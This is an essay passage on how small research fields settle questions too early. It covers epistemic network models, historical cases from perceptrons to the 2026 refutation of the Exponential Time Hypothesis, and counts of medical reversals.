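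Suppose the new treatment really is better, and each test has a 60 per cent chance of pointing the right way. The chance that both tests mislead is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Each misleading result multiplies a researcher's odds in favour of the new treatment by two-thirds, so two multiply them by four-ninths. After the four researchers compare results, even the most optimistic one's confidence in the new treatment has fallen from 0.66 to 0.46. Nobody now thinks the new treatment is probably better, so nobody tests it, and no new evidence can correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, her confidence would have been about 0.56 and she would have run another test.

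Nobody in this story made an error of reasoning. The group gets stuck because only people who use the new treatment produce evidence about it. Once everyone uses the old treatment, their further work produces no evidence about the new one. If results on the new treatment kept arriving whatever the researchers believed, they would eventually discover their mistake. A community gets stuck this way only when it wrongly drops the new treatment, because one that wrongly adopts it keeps seeing how badly it performs.

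Zollman then simulated larger groups. In each round, every researcher uses the method that currently looks better to them, sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. A run ends when everyone has gone back to the old method or everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one is better. Zollman compared three patterns of links: a ring, in which each researcher hears from two neighbours; a wheel, which is a ring plus one researcher at the centre linked to everyone; and a complete network, in which everyone hears from everyone.

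Over 10,000 runs for each group size, the ring reached the right answer most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was the fastest and the ring the slowest. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, density (the share of possible links that exist) predicted reliability better than any other common measure of a network's shape.

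A misleading result does less damage in a sparse network because fewer people hear of it. In groups of six, a disappointing round changed the behaviour of four times as many people in the complete network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still testing the new method, that person was almost three times as likely to stop in the next round in the complete network. But a sparse network also delays good results, so its members take much longer to agree.

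The comparison also bears on fields with a dominant figure. Bala and Goyal had shown that adding a "royal family" whom everyone watches can mislead an infinitely large population that would otherwise certainly find the truth. In this model the trouble comes from the number of links rather than from who holds them, since the complete network, where everyone is equally prominent, did worse than the wheel.

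The sparse networks preserve what Zollman later called transient diversity, in which researchers pursue different approaches long enough to test them before agreeing on one. Stubbornness can preserve it too. When researchers start with very firm opinions, a run of unlucky results does not change their minds, and the complete network becomes the best of the three because it eventually supplies enough evidence to persuade them. Firm opinions combined with sparse links can keep a group from agreeing at all.

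Wu and O'Connor (2021) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that when a field pursues several approaches, researchers who work on an inferior theory use up time and money, and in medicine they may harm patients. Individual researchers also have little reason to test an unpromising idea themselves, since each would rather read about the result after a colleague has tested it.

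### How general is the effect?

Zollman at first believed that the ring would beat the complete network whatever the model's parameter values. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a much wider range of values and found that for most of them the network's shape made no detectable difference to accuracy.

In Zollman's runs, the old method worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, so telling them apart was extremely hard. Rosenstock and colleagues kept ten researchers making 1,000 trials each per round and raised the new method's success rate. At 51 per cent the ring's advantage shrank to less than 2 per cent, and from 52.5 per cent upwards it was zero. The advantage also shrank in a larger group. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the complete network was right in 99.12 per cent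 of runs and the ring in all of them. However, the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

Sparse links between researchers therefore help only when the rival methods perform almost equally well, the researchers are few and each round brings little data. Rosenstock and colleagues call this odd advice, because researchers would have to share less data just when data are scarce. Having researchers who are more stubborn or explore more, or who require stronger evidence before accepting or rejecting a theory, would protect the group without hiding anything from its members.

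This objection greatly weakens the case for keeping researchers apart in general, but it is less reassuring for a small field with a hard question and few data, because the effect persists there. The model also understates how much harm a mistake can do in such a field. Its two methods are hard to tell apart because they work almost equally well, so a community that picks the wrong one loses very little. In real research, two theories can be just as hard to tell apart on the available evidence and still have very different consequences.

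Experiments with people have had mixed results. Wu and O'Connor describe one by Derex and Boyd in which teams of six developed imaginary technologies, each step building on earlier ones. Teams whose members all saw every innovation failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while partly separated teams often did, because they explored different paths and later combined what they had found. But Mason and Watts found that poorly connected groups generally did worse at solving problems. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) summarises another experiment, in which people estimated quantities after seeing one another's guesses. Estimates became more accurate in decentralised groups, because the most accurate members were the least swayed by others, but less accurate in centralised groups.

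### Smallness and density

Small fields tend to be dense, because in a field of twelve, each person can easily read everything the other eleven write. Researchers can use the models to study smallness and density separately, and the two turn out to do different kinds of harm.

In Zollman's model, a small group is more likely to get a misleading run of results. If two tests are each right 60 per cent of the time, both mislead in 16 per cent of cases. With a hundred such tests, the misleading results outnumber the good ones less than 2 per cent of the time. The density of links between researchers determines how many of them hear of a misleading run at once, and so how likely they are to all give up together. A large group is fairly safe at any density, and links mainly affect its speed. Density matters more in a small group, although cutting links does not give the group more data.

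Unlike in Zollman's model, the size of the community makes little difference in the cascade model. The chance of a wrong cascade is 2/7 for a thousand researchers and practically the same for twenty, because only the first few decisions convey any information. The models differ because every researcher in Zollman's model publishes fresh results, while most researchers in a cascade take a position without adding evidence.

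A field becomes more reliable as it grows only if newcomers bring their own evidence or arguments. If it grows from ten members to a hundred by recruiting people who have read the founders and found them convincing, we can infer little from its size about how well anyone has tested its assumptions. This matters for alignment because many people learned the field's starting points from the same few writers.

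### Wanting to fit in

In the models so far, researchers care only about being right. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) adds a desire to do what one's colleagues do. It begins with Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in Vienna who in 1847 made student doctors wash their hands. Deaths from childbed fever in the clinic plummeted, but other doctors rejected the practice.

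A researcher in their model rates method A as follows:

estimated success rate of A + *k* × (neighbours using A − neighbours using B)

and rates B in the corresponding way. The number *k* measures how much the researcher cares about fitting in. Results still pass freely between neighbours. In random networks of ten researchers, with success rates of 50 and 55 per cent, nearly all groups did well when *k* was tiny: 96 per cent ended up using the better method. At *k* = 0.1 the figure was 55 per cent, little better than tossing a coin.

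A value of 0.1 is large. If one more neighbour uses A than B, A gains 0.1 and B loses 0.1, a gap four times the real difference between the methods. The steep fall therefore describes people who care much more about matching their neighbours than about a modest improvement in results. When Weatherall and O'Connor made the better method's advantage larger, conformity did less harm.

Conformity also leads researchers to use methods they don't think are better. At *k* = 1, everyone used the same method in 99 per cent of runs, but everyone also believed it was the better one in only about 16 per cent. The American geneticists who signed a common statement on radiation in 1956 were in a similar position. In the model, this concealment is harmful because a researcher who privately favours the other method never tries it, and so produces no results that might persuade anyone else.

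The shape of the network matters much more once people want to fit in. At *k* = 0.1, the ring settled on the better method in 87 per cent of runs and the wheel in only 57 per cent, because the person at the centre of a wheel both influences everybody and is under pressure from them. Two tight cliques joined by a single link often ended up permanently using different methods. The member who provided the link had learned which method was better but kept using the clique's usual one.

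Weatherall and O'Connor found some exceptions. Conformity sometimes helped a ring reach the right answer sooner. In complete networks whose members occasionally ignored their colleagues and tried the method they privately preferred, strong conformity could even improve the outcome by stopping the group from converging too fast. Weatherall and O'Connor also admit that nobody can be sure conformity explains the Semmelweis case. Given what his colleagues believed about disease, they may instead have found his idea too implausible for his figures to convince them.

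### A little stubbornness

People also tend to discount evidence against what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2022) adds this bias to Zollman's model. The simulated researchers always accept their own results but may ignore a colleague's. The chance that they accept a colleague's result is λ raised to the power *t*, where λ is how likely they thought that result was beforehand and *t* is the strength of the bias. When *t* = 0, they accept every result. If they had given a result a 5 per cent chance, they accept it about 22 per cent of the time when *t* = 0.5 and 5 per cent of the time when *t* = 1.

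Groups with this bias reached the right answer more often than groups without it, in every kind of network that Gabriel and O'Connor tried. Biased researchers keep working on an idea after others would have dropped it, and sometimes the idea turns out to be good. The philosopher Karl Popper similarly wrote that science needs "a limited amount of dogmatism". The bias helped only a little when the question was easy, and biased groups always took longer to agree, sometimes much longer.

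The benefit depends on everyone remaining at least slightly open to persuasion. In a second version of the model, the simulated researchers threw out any result they had thought less likely than a fixed threshold. Groups then split into camps that no longer learned from each other, and when the threshold was high, fewer individuals ended up with true beliefs. For a long time, outsiders may find it hard to tell a permanent split from a slow argument that will eventually end.

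How fast a group settles depends on more than sparse links, conformity and bias. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared five factors: the density of the network, the size of the community, the strength of people's prior beliefs, learning methods that adapt as evidence comes in, and weak ties, which are loose links between groups that otherwise have little contact. They conclude that reducing the number of links is one of several ways to stop a community from settling on a bad theory too soon. They also found that greater accuracy often takes a lot of resources, so a field with little money may have reason to accept some risk of agreeing too early.

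### What researchers tell one another

Whether communication helps also depends on what people communicate. *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree* (Assaad, 2025) compared three kinds of communication in groups of ten. Researchers either shared their raw results, averaged their degrees of belief, or announced which side they favoured. When nobody was biased, sharing results worked best and averaging came second. Announcing a side generally left groups worse off than not communicating at all.

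One reason is that the researchers in Assaad's model treat each announcement as new evidence, even when a colleague is only repeating an old opinion. Real scientists are not usually that naive, and Assaad thinks this way of modelling testimony is too crude. But participants in the cascade experiments made a milder version of the same mistake. Assaad's researchers also keep collecting evidence whatever they believe, so they can't fall into Zollman's trap. This may be part of why sharing results looks so beneficial.

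In many network models of science, each researcher keeps only one set of estimates. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) examines this limitation. The paper's "pluralist" researchers keep two rival theories in mind, with predictions for each, and track how strongly the evidence favours one over the other. The example is the eighteenth-century dispute over whether burning things release a substance called phlogiston or take up oxygen. The phlogiston theory implied that things should lose mass when they burn, but some gain it.

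In the main experiment, 24 simulated researchers first saw evidence for phlogiston. The evidence then changed to favour oxygen, but only four researchers saw this clearly, while the other twenty got faint hints. When the researchers told one another how strongly they favoured each theory, the twenty came to favour oxygen. When they shared only their predictions under each theory, the twenty had not fully switched by the end of the simulation, and they changed their minds even more slowly than researchers who shared nothing. Changes of mind also spread faster when every researcher was connected to every other than when the network was divided into communities.

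This seems to contradict Assaad, who found that announcing a side did harm. But the pluralists share a graded measure of their accumulated evidence, not just the side they favour, and the best-informed people in this experiment are also right. The results suggest that dense links help a community correct itself once some members have good evidence, whereas Zollman's results show how such links can prevent anyone from collecting that evidence. Hallgren and colleagues do not test this second problem, because their researchers receive both theories ready-made, never choose which experiment to run and never abandon a theory altogether. Hallgren and colleagues also say that their work does not establish that pluralism improves scientific discovery.

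### Why the models do not fit any particular field

Researchers chose the figures in these models for convenience or took them from earlier ones, rather than measuring a research community. Zollman chose success rates of 50 and 50.1 per cent, and Gabriel and O'Connor kept the same difference so that the question would stay hard. Weatherall and O'Connor note that survival in the Semmelweis case would be about 90 per cent without handwashing and 97 per cent with it, but they used 50 and 55. Rosenstock and colleagues call the match between such models and real communities "loose at best", because nobody has a good sense of which communities resemble which model.

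Fitting a model to a real field would be difficult. The most important number is usually how much better one theory is than its rival, which researchers cannot know while the question is open. Citations and joint papers show some of the links between people, but not who changed whose mind or how much anyone cared about fitting in. The models also require each theory to have a success rate, such as 51 per cent, and many theories, including philosophical arguments about future machines, have no success rate in that sense.

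Researchers also have few real cases to check a model against. Zollman could run each network 10,000 times and count how often it went wrong, but a real field usually closes a question only once. A historian who finds that a close-knit community made a mistake can't tell from that case whether a looser one would have avoided it. Estimating the effect would require many comparable questions from many fields, with a reliable record of which answers later proved right. Danchev and colleagues had something like this for drugs and genes, because robots could test thousands of claims in the same way. They found that centralised communities produced less reliable claims, which is broadly consistent with the models but doesn't show which of the mechanisms was responsible.

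## What do the histories of small fields show?

Unlike Zollman's simulated researchers, real ones compete for money, misremember what a colleague proved and announce results before the last part is finished. In the five cases that follow, such behavior strongly affected how much harm early agreement did.

### Perceptrons

In the late 1950s the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a machine that learned from examples how to sort patterns. In its simplest form it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. After a mistake it adjusts the weights slightly. If any set of weights sorts all the examples correctly, this procedure will find one.

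Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT studied the tasks that no set of weights can do. In one such task, the machine receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. The weights are *a* and *b*, and the threshold is *t*.

1. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the answer should be no, so *t* is at least 0.
2. When only one input is 1, the answer should be yes, so *a* and *b* must each exceed *t*.
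3. When both inputs are 1, the total is *a* + *b*. This exceeds 2*t*, and so also exceeds *t*, and the machine wrongly answers yes.

Their book *Perceptrons* (1969) proved more general results of this kind for machines with a first layer of fixed detectors, each of which examines part of a picture. For example, such a machine can tell whether a picture has an odd number of black dots only if at least one detector examines the whole picture.

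The theorems are correct, but they apply to machines in which only one layer of weights can learn. With another layer, the two-input problem is easy. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third outputs yes if the first unit is active and the second is not. But nobody at the time had a good way to train the extra layer. Minsky and Papert wrote that extending the perceptron to many layers would probably be "sterile". They called this an intuitive judgment and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem.

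Much of the field came to remember the judgment as if it had been proved. In a 1996 study of the controversy, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran describes an "official history" in which Minsky and Papert had shown that neural networks could make no further progress and AI had to abandon them. He argues that this version prevailed because a rival approach was becoming established, with its own authorities and system for allocating resources. This was symbolic AI, which tried to produce intelligence by programming a computer with explicit symbols and rules.

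Neural networks and symbolic AI were not equally funded. Rosenblatt had support from the US Office of Naval Research, but its director of information sciences, Marvin Denicoff, said that the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, was spending much more on symbolic AI, according to KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*. Minsky had worked on neural networks before he helped build symbolic AI's institutions. He and Papert may have been sincere, but their side also stood to gain from a broad reading of their theorems. Once the money had gone, few people were left to test whether networks with several layers could learn. The field was like Zollman's doctors, who stop learning about a treatment once they stop using it.

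The question reopened in the mid-1980s, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised back-propagation. The method works backwards from the error in a network's output to calculate how each weight in each layer should change. Others had described versions of it earlier, including Paul Werbos in a 1974 thesis. Olazaran notes that the revival led researchers to rewrite the official history.

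The closure therefore lasted about 17 years. It was premature, since the theorems only justified giving up on single-layer machines for certain tasks. It is much harder to estimate how much the closure delayed progress. A few researchers, such as Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, kept working on neural networks throughout. Computers of the 1970s were also far too slow for the networks that later succeeded, so more funding might not have produced those networks anywhere near 17 years earlier.

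### The simple groups

Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry. All finite groups are built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups: a few infinite families, plus 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

Solomon recalls in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* that the classification seemed nearly finished in 1981. Two years later Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the work, announced that it was complete. The proof filled tens of thousands of journal pages, and hardly anyone could check it except the people who had written it. Gorenstein was relying on a long unpublished manuscript by Geoffrey Mason for one class, the quasithin groups, and the manuscript turned out to be incomplete.

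Most mathematicians carried on as though nothing was missing from the proof. Solomon (1995), in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification*, stated the theorem as the combined result of papers published mostly between 1955 and 1983. Aschbacher (2004), a leading participant, wrote that the proof was commonly dated to around 1980, although it had been "a bit controversial" even then.

The gap could have hidden a real error. Mathematicians predicted several sporadic groups years before anyone confirmed that they existed. The largest, the Monster, was predicted in 1973 and constructed in 1980. *The Classification* quotes a worry that somebody might have "disproved" the existence of another such group because they never really expected to find one. A failed search by people who were confident that nothing was there is weaker evidence than it looks.

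Aschbacher and Stephen Smith worked through the quasithin case in two volumes of about 1,200 pages, published in November 2004. They found no new groups, so the answer announced 21 years earlier was right, although the announcement had been premature.

The gap in the classification of finite simple groups seems to have done little harm. Mathematicians had used the theorem to prove many others before the gap was filled, and all of those survived. If a new group had turned up, they would have had to recheck every proof that relied on the list. Mathematicians often state when a proof depends on the classification, which would have made those proofs easier to find. The main lasting problem is that the proof of the classification is still hard to check. A project to write a shorter, more unified version began in the 1980s. In 2008, Solomon and Koichiro Harada had to fill another, smaller gap.

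### The first Americans

In the 1930s archaeologists found distinctive stone spear points near Clovis, New Mexico. They later dated the culture that made them to about 13,000 years ago, and for decades most archaeologists believed that the Clovis people were the first in the Americas. This was reasonable, because claims of older sites kept failing under scrutiny. The supposed tools were natural stones, or the dates were unreliable.

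Monte Verde, a campsite beside a creek in southern Chile, was the exception. Tom Dillehay's team began excavating there in the 1970s and found stone points, butchered mastodon ribs and a human footprint. They dated the camp to 14,500 years ago. Since people presumably reached Chile from the north, they must have been in North America earlier. Archaeologists argued over the site for about twenty years. In January 1997 a group of specialists, including prominent sceptics, visited the site and accepted its age, and most archaeologists then gave up the "Clovis first" view. Some have complained that the old view did harm, because excavators who expected nothing beneath a Clovis layer had little reason to dig deeper.

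Monte Verde came back into dispute in March 2026. Surovell (2026), in *A mid-Holocene age for Monte Verde challenges the timeline of human colonization*, reported the first independent investigation of the site in nearly fifty years. His team used radiocarbon and luminescence, which estimates when grains were last in sunlight, to date sediments exposed along the creek. They also identified a layer of volcanic ash about 11,000 years old and argued that it lies beneath the remains of the camp, which would make the camp younger than the ash. They estimated that the camp is between 8,200 and 4,200 years old. Surovell told Cowboy State Daily that Monte Verde was supposed to be "a settled matter of science" (*U.W. Archaeologist Shakes Scientific World With New Evidence Of Human Arrival*, 2026).

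The new dates are disputed too. Dillehay replied that they disregard "a vast body of well-dated cultural evidence", as KSL NewsRadio reported. Critics also disputed the geology and the choice of sampling places. Surovell's team answered that it had sampled within the site as well as upstream and downstream. The Debrief has since covered a rebuttal that defends the date of 14,500 years. As the editor's summary of Surovell's paper in *Science* points out, a single group had done most of the work on the site, so nobody had replicated the dating. That was a real weakness, whoever is right about the dates. The specialists who inspected the evidence in 1997 produced no new dates.

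Even if Surovell is right about Monte Verde, it does not follow that "Clovis first" is correct. The archaeologist David Meltzer, who is extremely sceptical of the new dates, told Live Science that the site is hardly the only one older than Clovis (*Monte Verde, one of the earliest Indigenous sites in South America*). The most striking of the others is White Sands in New Mexico, where people left footprints in the mud of an ancient lake.

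In 2021 researchers dated the prints to between 21,000 and 23,000 years ago, using seeds buried with them. Critics objected that the seeds came from a water plant, which can take up old carbon from groundwater and so appear too old. In 2023 the researchers dated pollen from land plants and also used luminescence, and both results matched the seed dates. In 2025 a team led by Vance Holliday, who had worked on the 2021 study, dated the lake mud itself and got about the same age. Three kinds of material and two methods now give similar dates, which is much better support than Monte Verde had. But the same researchers were involved in much of the work, and Surovell wants others to repeat it.

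Surovell has also argued that artefacts at several other early sites may have sunk into older soil. The Debrief describes him as one of a few archaeologists who think the belief in earlier arrivals has become a new orthodoxy. On balance, the evidence still favours people arriving before Clovis. But he is right that the field relied on one team's dates for decades, after spending the previous decades demanding proof from everyone who argued for an earlier arrival.

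### Polywater

Monte Verde went almost fifty years without an independent check, whereas polywater had many within a few years. According to Slate (2013), the Soviet chemist Nikolai Fedyakin reported in 1962 that water vapour condensing in very thin quartz tubes formed a liquid that he estimated was ten times as viscous as water and 40 per cent denser. Boris Deryagin, a far more eminent chemist in Moscow, took over the work. His version froze at −30 °C and boiled at 250 °C, as The Skeptic recounts in *Nothing but a Dirty Film?*. He presented it in England in 1966.

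The first independent check seemed to support Deryagin. A British group made the liquid and confirmed some of its odd properties. According to Distillations, they guessed that silicates had leached out of the glass. They doubted this because Deryagin had used quartz, which chemists thought would not dissolve that way. But because the group had repeated his procedure, they would also have repeated any contamination it caused.

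The field needed a chemical analysis, which took time because laboratories could make only tiny samples of polywater, weighing less than a millionth of a gram according to London South Bank University. In 1970 critics began to report impurities. Dennis Rousseau, a chemist at Bell Laboratories, played handball, wrung the sweat out of his shirt, evaporated it and examined the residue with infrared light. Time's *Doubts about Polywater* reported that the result resembled polywater's signature, and Rousseau published his findings in *Science* in January 1971.

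At a conference around that time, Deryagin accepted that his first samples might have been impure but insisted that the liquid kept its properties after purification. Unlike Weber, he later changed his mind, though he could have kept saying that his critics had failed to make the real thing. He and Churaev published a letter in *Nature*, *Nature of “Anomalous Water”* (Derjaguin and Churaev, 1973, using a different spelling of his name). That October, *Physics Today*'s *Anomalous water* (1973) reported that he now agreed with his opponents that impurities explained everything.

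Nothing has reopened the question since. Some samples contained only silica, and sweat is an unlikely explanation for the earliest experiments, so the popular story that polywater was just sweat is doubtful. But researchers did not need to identify the impurity in every tube to conclude that there was no new form of water. Some laboratories lost a few years to the episode, and one critic complained at the time that American scientists had been wasting their efforts.

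### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists can rarely prove that a problem needs a lot of computing time. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) calls such proofs "far beyond current techniques" for general models of computation. So researchers usually assume that one well-studied problem is hard, then prove that a fast method for another problem would also solve the first one quickly.

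Since 1999 they had often started from 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of rules about *n* switches. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and at least one of them must be in the position named. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying all the settings takes about 2^*n* steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, which is that for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. A better algorithm might reduce the exponent from *n* to *n*/3, but if ETH is true, no algorithm can reduce it below *cn*.

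Complexity theorists believed ETH mostly because many good people had looked for much faster algorithms and failed. William Gasarch wrote down his reasons around 2024 and published them unchanged after ETH was refuted, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He cited the failed attempts, called them "not mathematical evidence", and labelled his belief "just my opinion". Ryan Williams, another leading theorist, had put the chance that ETH was true at only 70 per cent, and the chance for a stronger version, SETH, at 25 per cent, according to a table that Seto reproduces in *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*. In practice the field treated the question as closed and built heavily on the answer, but its members said openly that they might be wrong.

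On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, found by its AI, that refutes both hypotheses. Its running time is 2 raised to roughly this power:

*n* × (log log *n*) / √(log *n*)

The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no fixed *c* can hold. But it shrinks very slowly: with logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored, it is 1/2 when *n* is 2^256, a number with 78 digits, and 1/16 when *n* is 2^65536. The algorithm is therefore no use in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

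The announcement included a computer-checked proof, and a day later Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation. Xu (2026) reported in *China Science Daily* that Impagliazzo and Paturi joined Williams in studying the OpenAI proof without pay. Impagliazzo said the first version he received was completely unreadable.

### Why the damage was easy to find

Hundreds of papers, perhaps thousands, depended on ETH, and nearly all of them stated it as an assumption, in theorems of the form "assuming ETH, no algorithm solves this problem faster than that". One well-known title, "Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time (unless SETH is false)", includes such a condition. When ETH failed, researchers could find the affected results by searching for its name.

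They could also see exactly what support each paper's conclusions had lost. Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding a clique, a set of points in a network that are all directly linked to one another. Researchers had proved that if ETH is true, no algorithm can find a clique of *k* points much faster than by checking every set of *k* points. That proof is still valid, but it no longer gives a reason to believe in this limit. The limit may still hold, because the failure of ETH and SETH "doesn't mean their implications are false", as Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

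The translation from 3-SAT to the other problem also survives, so researchers can reuse it with a weaker assumption. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) goes back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which says, roughly, that no algorithm can reduce the exponent from *n* to a smaller fixed power such as *n*^0.99. The new algorithm doesn't reduce it that far, because its saving is smaller than any fixed power of *n*.

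Planar 3-SAT, a version whose rules can be drawn as a network without crossing lines, shows how the repair works. Researchers can translate a 3-SAT instance of size *s* into a planar one of size about *s*². Suppose someone could solve planar instances of size *L* in 2^(*L*^0.4) steps. Since *L* is about *s*², they could solve the original in about 2^(*s*^0.8) steps, which the older hypothesis rules out. The same reasoning excludes the exponent *L*^(0.5 − ε) for any positive ε. ETH had excluded slightly more, namely every exponent that grows more slowly than √*L*.

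Brunner and colleagues list 19 groups of results and give a replacement bound for each. Where the exact bound depended on a logarithm, the replacement is noticeably weaker. In one clique problem on a *k* by *k* grid, the obvious method takes 2^(*k* log *k*) steps, and ETH implied that no algorithm could be much faster. The older hypothesis does not rule out an algorithm that takes 2^*k* steps. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers some of the finer bounds from a different standard assumption, though usually with an extra technical condition. Other finer bounds have no replacement yet. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) warns that many questions about whether an algorithm is the best possible are open again, and that theorists disagree about whether the weaker assumption is reasonable.

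They have some cause for doubt. Gasarch had also believed that two other problems, 3SUM and APSP, could not be solved substantially faster than by the standard methods. Anthropic found faster algorithms for both in the same month, although the gains were tiny. The exponent in 3SUM's running time fell from 2 to 1.9992. Gasarch suggests new conjectures with lower exponents, and jokes that they will last until an AI beats those too. A fourth conjecture he favoured, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true.

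### What a label can't do

Labels helped so much because ETH is a precise statement and authors knew when they were using it. Grant reviewers in the 1970s who turned down proposals because they believed nobody could train networks with several layers did not state that assumption, so nobody could later search for the projects it had stopped.

Labels show which work was built on an assumption, but not which work people never tried because they believed it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes mathematicians on a different conjecture that an AI disproved. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought the belief that the conjecture was true had probably limited human progress. Andrew Sutherland of MIT said that a problem's reputation for being hard can be self-fulfilling, because experts and students then spend less time on it. Something similar may have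 happened with ETH. Within days of the refutation, human researchers had posted simpler proofs, and a month later Cook (2026) described another in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. But a proof is easier to simplify than to discover, so this is only weak evidence that people could have found one earlier had they looked harder.

People outside the field also tend to drop the label. In 2016 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi complained about press reports that presented conditional results as facts. Fortnow replied in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that theorists had no tools for proving strong results without assumptions, and that the strongest assumptions might be false, although he thought nobody was likely to disprove them soon. After the refutation, a *WIRED* headline went to the other extreme, quoting a verdict that decades of research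 were "irrelevant".

### The cases compared

Monte Verde has its own row in this table because archaeologists closed and reopened the question of its age separately from "Clovis first".

| Question | Who closed it, and on what grounds | What reopened it | How long it stayed closed | Result and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can neural networks progress? | Symbolic AI researchers and funders, from theorems about one trainable layer | A practical way to train several layers | About 17 years | Wrong; an unknown amount of lost research |
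| Is the list of finite simple groups complete? | Leaders of the project, from a nearly complete proof | A missing case | 21 years until the repair | Right; little harm |
| Were Clovis people the first Americans? | American archaeologists, because older claims kept failing | Monte Verde | Several decades | Probably wrong; older sites may have gone unexplored |
| Is Monte Verde 14,500 years old? | Specialists who inspected one team's evidence | Independent dating | 29 years | In dispute; a key site went unchecked |
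| Is polywater a new form of water? | Chemists, from analyses that found impurities | Nothing | More than 50 years so far | Right that it is not; a few years of work |
| Does 3-SAT need exponential time? | Complexity theorists, from failed searches for a fast algorithm | An algorithm found by AI | 27 years | Wrong; many results need a new assumption |

This table can't show how often fields close questions wrongly. The cases were chosen because they ended differently, so the mix of right and wrong answers reflects that choice. They are also famous, and historians have less reason to write about questions that a field closed quietly and correctly. To estimate the error rate, researchers would have to choose questions before knowing how they turned out.

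## How often are closed questions reopened?

Medicine comes closest to meeting that requirement. Doctors keep running trials of treatments they already use, and a researcher can read every issue of a journal and count the results of all such trials in it, famous or not. Each trial reopens a closed question on a small scale, and may confirm the treatment's value or show that it does no good.

### Retesting medical practices

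*A decade of reversal* (2013), by the oncologist Vinay Prasad and colleagues, is the best-known count. They read all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of these, the practice did no better than a lesser treatment, which they called a reversal. In 138 it did better, which they called a reaffirmation, and the other 79 were inconclusive.

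Two later counts looked at other journals. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered up to 15 years of the leading general journals, and *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covered ten years of cancer journals.

| Count | Journals | Tests of established practice | Reversals | Rate |
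|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | One general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals* | Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

Herrera-Perez and colleagues report 13 per cent because they divide by all 3,017 randomised trials they read. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, which were not yet established and so could not be overturned. Leaving those trials out gives the 24 per cent in the table.

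The rates also depend on what counts as a reversal. Herrera-Perez and colleagues searched for systematic reviews, which pool the trials on a question, to check each reversal against other evidence. Reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive about 109. The other 78 had no review. Counting only the confirmed reversals lowers the rate from 24 to 13 per cent. In the cancer journals, the same rule leaves 20 reversals out of 495, or 4 per cent.

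"Established" is a loose term here too. National guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke, until a trial of about 2,500 patients found clots in 10 per cent of those who wore them and 10.5 per cent of those who didn't. Doctors had plainly closed that question. But the same list includes a trial in which dieters who wore activity trackers lost less weight over two years than those who didn't. The trackers were popular, which is much weaker evidence that doctors thought the question was settled.

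### How long medical conclusions last

Another approach is to track how long a set of conclusions holds up. *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) followed 100 systematic reviews and found new evidence important enough to require an update for 57 of them. The median time before such evidence appeared was 5.5 years, but for 23 reviews it took less than two years, and 7 were already out of date when they were published.

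Updating a review is a much smaller change than reversing its conclusion. Shojania and colleagues counted a review as out of date if, for instance, new trials changed the estimated size of an effect by half, even if the treatment still worked. Doctors can use their figure to judge how often to look again, but it is little help in estimating how often the earlier answer was wrong.

In *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, Poynard and colleagues (2002) assessed more directly whether conclusions remain true. They collected 474 conclusions about the liver diseases cirrhosis and hepatitis from articles published between 1945 and 1999, and judged how each one stood in 2000. They considered 60 per cent still true, 19 per cent obsolete and 21 per cent false. They estimated that half of such conclusions would no longer be true or relevant after 45 years.

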